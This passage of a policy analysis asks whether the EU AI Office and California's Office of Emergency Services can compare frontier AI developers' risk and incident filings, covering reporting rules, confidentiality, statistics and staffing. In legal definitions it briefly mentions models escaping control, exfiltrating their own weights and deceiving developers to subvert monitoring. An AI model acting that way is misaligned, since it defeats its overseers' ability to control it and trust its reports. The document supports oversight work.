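# Can the EU AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services analyse frontier AI risk across companies?

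## What the two bodies receive, and what it takes to analyse it across companies

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments worry that these abilities might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and that a model might escape the control of the people who run it. The companies hold most of the evidence about these risks, and for several years they decided for themselves how much of it to share. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

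Two laws now require these companies to report to a public body. Under the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, they report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, they report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Each report, or filing, describes one company. Cross-industry analysis combines filings from several developers to find shared causes, trends or a total level of risk that no single filing shows. Whether either body can do this depends first on what the filings contain and who may read them, and then on the body's staff, money and expertise.

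### The two bodies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not a separate agency. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online edition of the Act, defines the Office as a function of the Commission and every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and more than 125 staff. The AI Safety unit assesses the most capable models, while other units deal with robotics, health and innovation policy. The Act empowers the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions.

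Cal OES coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes, floods and other emergencies. As late as July 2025, SB 53 would have had the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, run the incident reporting system for frontier AI, according to a committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025). The final text gave that system to Cal OES and made the Attorney General the only official who can sue over a violation, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not empower Cal OES to demand further documents from a developer or to test a model.

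### What developers send to the AI Office

The EU duties fall on any "provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale to the products that others build on the model. Article 52, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the relevant rules, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for classification as a model with systemic risk.

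Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Of these duties, only incident reporting expressly requires a filing. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, this covers incidents from a model's development as well as from its use.

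A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

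The deadlines and contents of filings come from a code of practice, not from Article 55 itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance or may do so in another way. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out three kinds of filing for the companies that sign.

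The safety and security framework covers the whole company. It explains how the company sorts risks into tiers, which safeguards each tier calls for, and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also includes estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of approving the framework or an update to it.

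The model report covers one model, or several closely connected ones, and is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay. The company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a broad outline of its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Only national security laws justify redactions. A company sends an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

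Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, which run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or a model's own transfer of them out of secure storage;
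- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

The five-day category has no separate counterpart in the Article 3 definition, so the code is more specific than the Act on this point. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report no later than 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis and any patterns in the company's monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not, and a near miss alone does not require an incident report.

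The Commission has also supplied a common form for reporting serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the form to 4 November 2025 and says its fields follow the code's requirements. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts that this principle will hold in practice. This matters for analysis because a company that fears sanctions has a reason to read the definition of a serious incident narrowly.

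### What developers send to Cal OES

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the statute provides civil penalties only for large ones.

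A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation built to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

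Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

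The two laws therefore cover different events. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the EU code would have five days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 would not require a report of the theft itself because its clause on weights requires death or injury, though there are proposals to widen the definition. Its clause on deception, however, requires no harm and covers internal company conduct that might never meet the EU definition.

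A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or another public safety agency, so Cal OES may not be the first to know. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The developer may, but need not, amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same channel.

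Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a second filing, the internal-use risk summary, which covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. It is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. These summaries could be the more useful of the two filings because they concern systems that outsiders may never see, but the statute does not specify their length, format or method. Developers publish the remaining SB 53 documents, the frontier AI frameworks and the transparency reports for new models, on their websites. They may redact these documents, and Cal OES has no right to the unredacted text.

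Cal OES might also lose some of its incident reports. The act, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets Cal OES designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then comply with those rules instead, and the rules don't have to require any report to California.

### Who may read the filings

The AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, covers information that companies send under the EU code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the rule's purpose in general terms: everyone who applies the Act should respect the confidentiality of what they obtain and protect, in particular, trade secrets, intellectual property, and public and national security interests.

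SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES must also limit access to the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This provision does not mention the summaries or any foreign authority, so a Cal OES analyst who saw a pattern in the summaries would have no express statutory route for sending them to a federal testing body. SB 53 also provides no express route for sharing incident reports with the AI Office, although many of the same companies file with both Cal OES and the AI Office.

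### From single filings to a picture of the industry

Cross-industry analysis has six steps. Article 55 places its duties on providers. It sets no deadline for the AI Office to read a report and does not require the Office to compare reports or publish findings, though the Office's broader tasks of monitoring compliance and investigating infringements allow all of this. SB 53 does give Cal OES duties, at the beginning and end of the process.

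| Step | Skill it needs | AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: receive, log and protect filings | Records management, information security | Must treat filings as confidential | Must set up both reporting channels and protect internal-use summaries |
| Triage: decide which filings need attention first | Enough technical knowledge to spot a grave case in a brief account | Permitted | Must review developers' incident reports; may review the public's; no express duty to review summaries |
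| Common terms: make filings comparable | Model evaluation and measurement | Permitted; its tasks include building evaluation methods and benchmarks | Permitted |
| Linking: find events with a shared cause | Incident investigation, computer forensics | Permitted; can request more information | Permitted |
| Total risk: judge the danger from all developers together | Risk modelling, with expertise in biology, cybersecurity and AI | Permitted | Permitted |
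| Acting or publishing | Law, policy, clear writing | May request measures and impose sanctions | Must report yearly on incidents from 2027; may pass incident reports on |

The middle steps are the difficult ones, and neither law expressly requires them. Comparison is hard because each company chooses its own scales. The EU code accepts risk estimates as a word such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution, and each signatory defines its own risk tiers. California's bill prescribes no particular standards for developers' disclosures, as a State Assembly committee observed in September 2025. Two companies could both report a moderate biological risk after tests of different difficulty. To put the reports on one scale, an analyst has to know how each company ran its tests and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities.

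A shared vocabulary for incidents would also help, because European authorities can receive reports of them by more than one route. Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. A developer might report an incident with a faulty model under Article 55, while another company reports the failure of a product built on that model under Article 73. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) excluded Article 55 reports but sought to align incident monitoring with the OECD's common reporting framework.

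Linking incidents across companies requires knowing their causes, which companies tend to report late. If attackers used the same technique to get past the safeguards of three companies' models, the initial EU reports would describe three chains of events, perhaps in different words. The root cause analyses might not come until the final reports, weeks or months later. SB 53 does not require a root cause analysis.

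The EU code also relies on somebody making these links. A signatory should update its model report after a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", which may well belong to a competitor. It can do so only if it hears of the incident, and the competitor's filing is confidential. However, the code commits signatories to take account of relevant information that the AI Office passes to them. The Office could therefore warn one company about a weakness it had found in another's filing, if its staff recognised the weakness as common and could describe it without revealing secrets.

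No filing under either law states the total risk across companies. The EU code requires each signatory to judge whether the overall systemic risk from its own models is acceptable, but six such judgements do not establish whether the industry's combined risk is acceptable, because the risks may share causes or compound one another. An analyst could still use the frameworks to compare the dates by which companies expect to cross their next risk tiers, then check those dates against the six-month development plans in the model reports. This would give an early view of where the industry is heading. The Office could use it to prepare its own tests, but someone would first have to work out how far the companies' different tiers describe the same capability.

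From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This requirement does not cover internal-use summaries. Because there are only a handful of developers, even a brief description of an incident may reveal which developer was involved, so a cautious agency might publish little more than the number of incidents.

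### Why counting incidents will not be enough

A count would reveal little even if every developer reported faithfully. Take an illustrative case with invented numbers: six developers file for four quarters, and none reports an incident. That gives 24 developer-quarters without an event. Assume that each developer has the same probability p of an incident in any quarter, and that one quarter has no influence on another. The probability of no incidents at all is (1 − p)^24. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

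(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A year without a reported incident is thus compatible with a true rate as high as about 12% per developer per quarter. At that rate, the six companies together would have slightly more than a 50% chance of at least one incident each quarter. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 developer-quarters without an incident, or more than twelve years, by which time the models in use would have little in common with those at the start.

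Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the same six developers reported two incidents in one year and four in the next, the increase could be due to chance. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, four or more of the six incidents would fall in the second year about 34% of the time.

These figures are, if anything, optimistic. They assume that companies notice every incident and classify it correctly, and that incidents are independent, but attackers could use one new technique against several developers in the same week. The EU code also lets a company combine several similar incidents in one report, so there may be fewer reports than incidents.

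With so few developers, the work depends more on technical judgement of single cases than on statistics. One well-documented case of a model deceiving its developer could matter more than several years of filings that report no incidents, if a competent reader can tell whether the behaviour was real or an artefact of the setting, whether the safeguards failed for a reason peculiar to that company, and whether other companies' models are likely to do the same. That reader needs experience of testing these models and the evidence behind the report. The EU code commits signatories to supply larger random samples of evaluation inputs and outputs if the AI Office asks. Under SB 53, a reviewer at Cal OES who needs more detail than the "short and plain statement" gives has to rely on the developer's willingness to provide it.

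## The EU AI Office: staff, budget and recruitment

Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, it hires under the Commission's staff rules and depends on the EU budget for new posts. It belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. A Commission decision of 24 January 2024 created the Office, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The Commission formed the Office by restructuring an existing department of DG CONNECT and chose Lucilla Sioli to lead it, as Table.Media reported in *AI Office* (2024).

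Only two of the Office's six units, AI Safety (A3) and Regulation and Compliance (A2), enforce the AI Act. A2 contributes to investigations and sanctions. The European Commission's organisation chart shows two advisers outside the units, one for science and one for international affairs.

### How many people supervise frontier models

In May 2024 the Commission said that the Office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss, in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), counted around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act.

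Published counts for 2026 vary, partly because they cover different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the highest figure for the AI Safety unit in June, in reply to an MEP who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Journalists published lower figures in the days before the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Stan (2026) gave the lowest in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Soares (2026) obtained a breakdown by unit from a Commission official for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Croatian site tportal relayed the news site Politico's own count in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Politis'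 *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a single total for the two enforcing units.

The latest count comes from a New York Times article on governments and AI, published on 27 September. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) repeated the figure on 6 October.

| Date in 2026 | AI Safety unit | Regulation and Compliance unit | Whole Office | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
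| June | over 40 | – | more than 140 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July | 36 | – | – | Stan |
| 30 July | 38 | 34 | 145 | Commission official, in Soares |
| About 31 July | 71 for the two units together | (included at left) | – | Politis |
| About 1 August | 37 | – | – | Politico, in tportal |
| 27 September | about 40 | – | – | New York Times, in Uuk |

The July figures differ by at most two people, and 37 plus 34 equals the 71 that Politis reported. Virkkunen's June figure may be higher because some staff left afterwards, or because staff on loan from national governments were counted differently. The September figure is a round number, so it doesn't show that the unit has grown since it gained its new powers.

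According to the official's breakdown, about half of the Office's staff (72 of 145) enforce the Act, and about a quarter (38) work in the unit that assesses the most capable models. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so not all 38 can evaluate a model. A bare majority would be 20 people. Split evenly, that would put five on each of the four systemic risks the Commission has singled out: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. If the unit's strength is in cybersecurity, the other three risks may have fewer.

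### Money and the posts planned for 2027

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, a figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. The article does not state the period or the kinds of cost that either sum covers, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

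The plans for new staff are clearer. Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 additional employees for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget procedure. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from 31 July, describes an expansion by 38 people as already under way, which makes it sound more certain than it was. The European Commission (2026) estimated in a July call for applications that the Office would have about 40 openings for contract agents during 2027. These are probably largely the same posts as the 38, so adding the two figures together risks double counting.

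The call also allows the Commission to adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment, depending partly on negotiations over the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. If all 40 people joined and nobody left, the two enforcing units would have about 112 staff by the end of 2027. Politis expects the two units to share the posts, so the AI Safety unit would get only some of them.

In December 2024 the AI Office advertised jobs for legal and policy officers at about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). At those rates, 40 people would cost between €2 million and €4.1 million a year in basic pay. Even the higher sum is under a tenth of the reported budget, which suggests that getting permission to create posts and finding people to fill them are harder than paying their salaries.

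The Commission has recruited faster for another digital law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and a separate Commission team enforces it. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025) announced about 60 recruitments in one call. That is 50% more than the AI Office expects in all of 2027, for a team that was already larger, as Christoph (2026) noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

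### What the Digital Omnibus adds to the workload

The new staff will also have new work. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to simplify the application of the AI Act, and negotiators reached a political agreement on them in May 2026. Until then, national authorities were to oversee AI systems while the AI Office oversaw general-purpose models. Commission slides in a Council of the European Union document describe a problem with this division when a system is built on such a model. A company selling a chatbot that runs on its own model would have had one supervisor for the chatbot and another for the model.

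The Omnibus also makes the Office responsible for the chatbot when the same company provides both the chatbot and its underlying model. The Office becomes responsible, too, for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, the Office must coordinate this work with the authorities that supervise compliance with the Digital Services Act, so that companies do not face duplicate requests and sanctions.

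Some of this work will arrive later, because the Omnibus also postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for standalone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. However, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with a machine since 2 August 2026, and from 2 December the Act will ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Office must also read the complaints it receives through three new channels, which Politis lists as one for citizens and businesses, one for whistleblowers at AI companies and one for firms that build products on other companies' models.

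The wider remit could help cross-industry analysis, because an analyst who sees complaints about a chatbot alongside the developer's report on the underlying model may notice a weakness that the report missed. Companies also produce risk assessments under the DSA, and the Commission has now designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised, recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. But a labelling complaint from a named complainant is easier to treat as urgent than a comparison across companies that nobody has requested. Because the Office has so few staff, the additional duties are likely to take time away from such comparisons before they contribute to them.

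### Why the Office struggles to hire

Most of the jobs advertised in the July 2026 call are for contract agents in Function Group IV, a grade for graduate-level work. The call covers technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists at this grade, and paralegals one grade lower. According to a European Commission (2026) notice from the same month for an AI Office legal officer, contracts of this kind generally last no more than six years in any EU institution.

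This limit matters for work that compares filings over time. A specialist who joined in early 2025 would generally have to leave or find a different kind of post by early 2031, when several years of reports from the same companies would have accumulated. Experts on loan from national governments may leave sooner. In July 2024 the European Commission (2024) sought 20 of them, including six technology specialists, for one year with possible extensions of up to four.

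Pay is the most obvious difficulty. Transformer reported that the Office's recent job notices offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from industry. No public body matches top private-sector salaries, but the UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

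Hiring is also slow. The Office opened its first calls on 7 March 2024, for administrative assistants and for technology specialists such as research scientists and software engineers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Nine months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described those calls as still "undergoing recruitment". People who can test frontier models for biological risk are unlikely to remain available that long. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

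Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes many people with the relevant experience, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule required this balance, but the notice for the legal officer post refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so nationality plays some formal part. Siddhi Pal of Interface said that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many people in it preferred the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. The UK institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

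The most senior technical posts stayed vacant for a year or more. The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Sioli filled in while also running the whole Office. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Applications for lead scientific adviser, whose work includes evaluating models, closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant a year later. By the end of July 2026, Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, held a post that Politis calls chief scientific adviser, which is probably the same job.

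Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, including telecoms regulation, roaming charges and the distribution of EU research funds. He has no specific background in AI safety, as the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος noted in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). This may matter less than it seems, because the head of a unit in a large bureaucracy has to win posts in budget negotiations and get investigations through the Commission's procedures, and a long-serving official is well placed to do both. But technical judgement has to come from the staff below him and from Abate, so losing even one experienced evaluator could weaken the unit's technical judgement.

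Wout Schellaert tested models for OpenAI as a consultant in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026.

### How large should the unit be?

Pour Demain, a think tank, wants the Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites its finding that the Office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he does not give the calculation behind the figure of 160. The figure is best treated as an aspiration, because readers can't tell how it would change if the number of providers doubled or companies did more of the testing themselves.

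The target of 160 people is ambitious. If "supervisory capacity" means both enforcing units, the Office has 72 people and would still be almost 50 short after the recruitment planned for 2027, even if nobody left. If it means the AI Safety unit alone, that unit would have to more than quadruple. In 2024, Voss called for over 200 people to implement the Act.

Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at Pour Demain, told Politico that resources were not everything and that the Office also needed competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. His assessment is a better guide to the near future than the target for 2030. If the Office adds another 40 posts on six-year contracts, with the same pay and the same delays, it could gain lawyers and operations staff but hardly any more people who can judge a test of a frontier model.

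One argument for a small unit is that it supervises few companies. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She said about 35 people work on enforcement, a figure that matches the size of either enforcement unit but not the two combined. SaferAI was among the organisations behind an open letter in July 2026 that urged Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". According to Soares, the letter is about the will to enforce, including through fines. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

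Developers also do much of the work, since signatories of the code of practice run their own evaluations. The Office can begin with questions instead of formal investigations. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's preferred initial tool. Delescluse said at an event earlier in 2026 that his unit was already in dialogue with most providers. The Office also gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and can call on outside experts.

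The unit has had trouble hiring, but it has hired well. Jan Brauner, its first member of staff, was previously a researcher at the University of Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. A few people who have worked at a developer or a testing body can spot a weak evaluation much faster than a larger team of generalists.

How far this argument goes depends on how thoroughly the unit checks each report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers each send five model reports a year, counting new models and updates, and that 20 technical staff each have 42 working weeks:

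- 6 × 5 = 30 reports a year
- 20 × 42 = 840 person-weeks available
- a paper review by four people for three weeks: 30 × 12 = 360 person-weeks, or 43% of the total
- a review that repeats important tests, by four people for eight weeks: 30 × 32 = 960 person-weeks, or 114% of the total

On these assumptions, a small unit can read everything carefully and still have time for other work, but it cannot verify everything. If it followed Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few providers, verification would become feasible for some of them. The calculation leaves out incidents, which can happen at any time, and companies outside the code. Christoph points out that providers that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail. This also creates more work for the Office.

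The case for a small unit is therefore fairly strong for supervising companies one at a time, but weaker for cross-industry analysis, which is additional work. Dialogues may even make comparison harder, because what one company explains in a meeting helps staff working on other companies only if someone records it in comparable terms.

### Who does the cross-industry work?

A team for this work would need model evaluators, incident investigators, a risk modeller, and biology and cybersecurity specialists who can explain what an attacker could do with the capabilities a test reveals.

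The unit does not need a large team if it first builds a common scale for rating developers. With such a scale, an analyst who covers six developers and four kinds of risk rates each developer once for each risk, which makes 24 ratings. Without one, the analyst has to compare the developers in pairs, which takes 15 comparisons for each risk, or 60 in total. With ten developers, the figures are 40 ratings and 180 comparisons. However, building the scale is research, and it requires the same evaluators the unit needs for individual cases.

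The Office's published tasks, such as building benchmarks and investigating infringements, are close to analysing risk across companies but do not explicitly include it. The European Commission also plans an AI Observatory to track trends, but its stated purpose includes assessing AI's impact on particular sectors, and it is linked to a forum on AI adoption, not to the companies' risk filings. The AI Safety unit is the natural place for cross-company analysis, but the organisation chart does not show it as a separate function.

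Job notices support the same conclusion. *The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the first call for technology specialists, whose duties included analysing systemic risks from general-purpose models and investigating infringements in multi-disciplinary case teams. The first duty could include comparing companies, but each case team investigates a suspected infringement by one provider. The DSA team's 2025 call had one profile for data scientists and applied researchers and another for specialists in traffic measurement, while the AI Office's four profiles for 2027 include only one technical title, the general "Technology Specialist".

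Delescluse could still assign two or three people to the task without creating a new unit or waiting for the 2027 budget. If the existing unit had 20 technical staff, an illustrative figure, this would divert 10% to 15% of its technical capacity from supervising individual companies.

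## California's Office of Emergency Services: two positions for frontier AI

The AI Safety unit in Brussels had 38 people in July 2026. California's 2026-27 budget pays for two positions at Cal OES to handle frontier developers' filings. The two staff will work inside an agency with almost 2,000 positions, some in cybersecurity and threat analysis. What Cal OES can do with the filings therefore depends on who is hired and how much help they get from the rest of the agency.

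### A large agency with a small AI budget

Besides responding to disasters, Cal OES helps cities and counties plan for them, manages recovery, obtains money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency and distributes grants, for example to services for victims of crime. The governor's budget proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for this work in 2026-27, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on 5 March. The programme for grants and disaster funding accounted for $2.4 billion and about 641 positions, emergency management for $271 million and 533 positions, and public safety communications for $306 million and 257 positions.

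The $3 billion is a poor guide to how many analysts the agency could employ, because about $2.2 billion of it is federal money, which rises and falls with disasters. Three revisions in the State of California's *2025-26 State Budget* added more than $3.4 billion in federal disaster reimbursements. Cal OES cannot spend such money on reading AI risk assessments.

For SB 53, the governor requested two positions and $618,000 a year from the General Fund, the state's main account. The requests for Cal OES's other new duties are a better comparison than its total budget. The same briefing lists three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, and two positions and $717,000 in the first year for a "playbook" on sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, which a separate law, AB 979, requires. The administration seems to have budgeted for SB 53 much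 as it would for any other new law.

The request was for setting up the two reporting channels. The briefing's description of the request does not mention analysing the reports received, although SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports.

The final budget agreement, which legislative leaders and the governor announced on 26 June 2026, kept the two positions and the $618,000 a year, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The report specifies a job class for the California Department of Technology, which also has duties under SB 53 (Information Technology Manager II), but none for Cal OES. The budget papers do not show whether the money will pay for model evaluators, systems administrators or emergency planners, or whether anyone has started work.

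Filling the positions could take most of the budget year. The Department of Technology planned to advertise jobs on a new procurement team by August 2026, choose candidates between September and January, and reach full capacity in April 2027 (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, April 2026). At a similar pace, Cal OES's two recruits would still be learning the job at the start of 2027. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the budget year that funds the positions began, so existing staff had to cover at least those six months.

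### Eight positions for the Department of Justice

Three departments share the state's work under SB 53, and Cal OES has two of their eleven positions.

| Department | Main tasks under SB 53 | Positions | Money in 2026-27 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Both reporting channels, review of incidents, annual report on them | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 a year |
| Department of Justice | Enforcement, whistleblower reports, annual report on them | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year |
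| Department of Technology | Annual advice on which models and companies the law should cover | 1 | The manager's post, plus $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants | The manager's post |

The Attorney General's Department of Justice has four times as many positions as Cal OES for the same law. The California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists them as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the department's Consumer Protection Section. The estimate also includes outside consultants, but the analysis does not give their share of the money. Consultants could include people who understand frontier models, but because the department brings lawsuits, it might equally spend the money on expert witnesses.

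According to the floor analysis, this estimate from the Department of Justice covered the costs of setting up reporting mechanisms and reviewing critical incident reports, as well as investigations and enforcement. Responsibility for the incident reports then moved to Cal OES, but the governor's budget still proposed eight positions for the Department of Justice. Senate staff found that request roughly consistent with the earlier estimate. One possible reason the positions stayed with the department is that it had always expected enforcement to take up most of its time.

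The Attorney General and Cal OES could still help each other. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. An analyst who compared those reports with the developers' filings might find an incident that a developer had failed to report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law permits the Attorney General and Cal OES to pass on both kinds of report. It does not require either office to compare them.

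### How the task came to Cal OES

California came close to creating a specialised body. SB 1047, a broader bill from 2024, would have imposed safety duties as well as transparency requirements on developers. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of its findings, which is close to cross-industry analysis. It could also have charged fees, so its budget could have grown with the number of developers, whereas Cal OES has to compete with schools and health care for General Fund money.

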